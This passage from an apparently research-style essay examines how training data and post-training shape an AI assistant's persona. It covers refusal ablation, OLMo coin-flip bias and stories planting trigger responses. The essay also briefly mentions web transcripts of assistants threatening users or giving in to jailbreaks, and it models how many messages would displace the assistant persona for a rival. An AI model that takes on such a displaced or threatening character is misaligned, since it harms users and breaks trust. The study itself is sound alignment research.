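A small share of new features can also have a large effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing the single direction behind refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection of inserted concepts from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The model already had much of this ability, but refusal training had suppressed it. The same could be true of characters that a model seems unable to write.

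### More reinforcement learning since 2025

Marks and colleagues judge that the persona selection model held up during 2025 despite the growth in post-training, but they base this on intuition and offer no measurements. They cite mixed evidence on whether post-training teaches models anything fundamentally new. In one 2025 study, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training text, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

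The notebook file mildly supports their judgement, because Opus 4.6 came out after the year in question and still wrote like a base model outside the chat format. The OLMo results are some evidence against it, since reinforcement learning increased both OLMo's coin-flip bias in the user's turn and its ability to recognize its own text outside the assistant's turn. If nostalgebraist's impression that newer assistants are less coherent characters is right, it would also count against the model.

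The kind of training may matter more than the amount. OLMo also has a "Think" version for reasoning, which went through the same sequence of stages and showed no coin-flip bias after any of them. Nguyen attributes this to a difference in the pairs of replies, since the ordinary chat version learned from rankings of how an assistant behaved, and the Think version from comparisons between a strong reasoner's output and a weak one's. If most of the reinforcement learning that companies have added since 2025 rewards correct mathematics and working code, it may have done little to spread the assistant's character. However, OLMo is small by current commercial standards, and nobody seems to have published coin-flip results for successive Claude or GPT releases.

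### Earlier assistants in the training text

Newer models may also have a stronger assistant persona before post-training begins. The essay *llms roleplay characters* points out that the first proper chatbot had no training data about the persona it was supposed to play. The robots in fiction didn't behave like a chat assistant. Current models have been trained on a great deal of text about how language models behave. Marks and colleagues think each generation may add to a concept of an AI assistant that the next one builds on.

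*Story Imprinting* (2026) trains models on stories whose characters respond to a trigger in different ways, and finds that the assistant then tends to respond like the character that most resembles it. The effect also appears in base models given a persona through a few sample conversations, so it doesn't depend on post-training. Transcripts of real assistants resemble the assistant more than any story does, so they should influence it at least as much.

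Suppose that post-training multiplies the assistant's odds by 10,000. If a base model trained without transcripts starts with odds of 1 to 10 in favour of the assistant, it ends at 1,000 to 1. If transcripts raise the starting odds to 10 to 1, the same post-training brings them to 100,000 to 1. If each message shifts the odds tenfold towards a rival, displacing the assistant would then take five messages instead of three.

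But the web also contains transcripts of assistants that threatened users or gave in to jailbreaks, and training on these makes a model more likely to portray the assistant that way. When Tice and colleagues filtered most discussion of AI out of the training data, the model made fewer misaligned choices, so on balance that text had made the assistant's character worse.

The coin flip is a rough check on whether a base model has already absorbed the assistant's preferences, since such a model should favour the harmless task. In OLMo's base model, the bias towards the harmless task peaks at 0.31 late in the network, then falls to 0.10 in the final layers. This bias could come from a partly formed assistant, or harmless tasks could simply be more common in ordinary text. Sonnet 4.5's base model treated the coin as fair, although it was probably trained on many chatbot transcripts. A proper test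 would be to train two base models that differ only in whether they saw such transcripts, give both the same post-training, and measure how much evidence it takes to displace each assistant.
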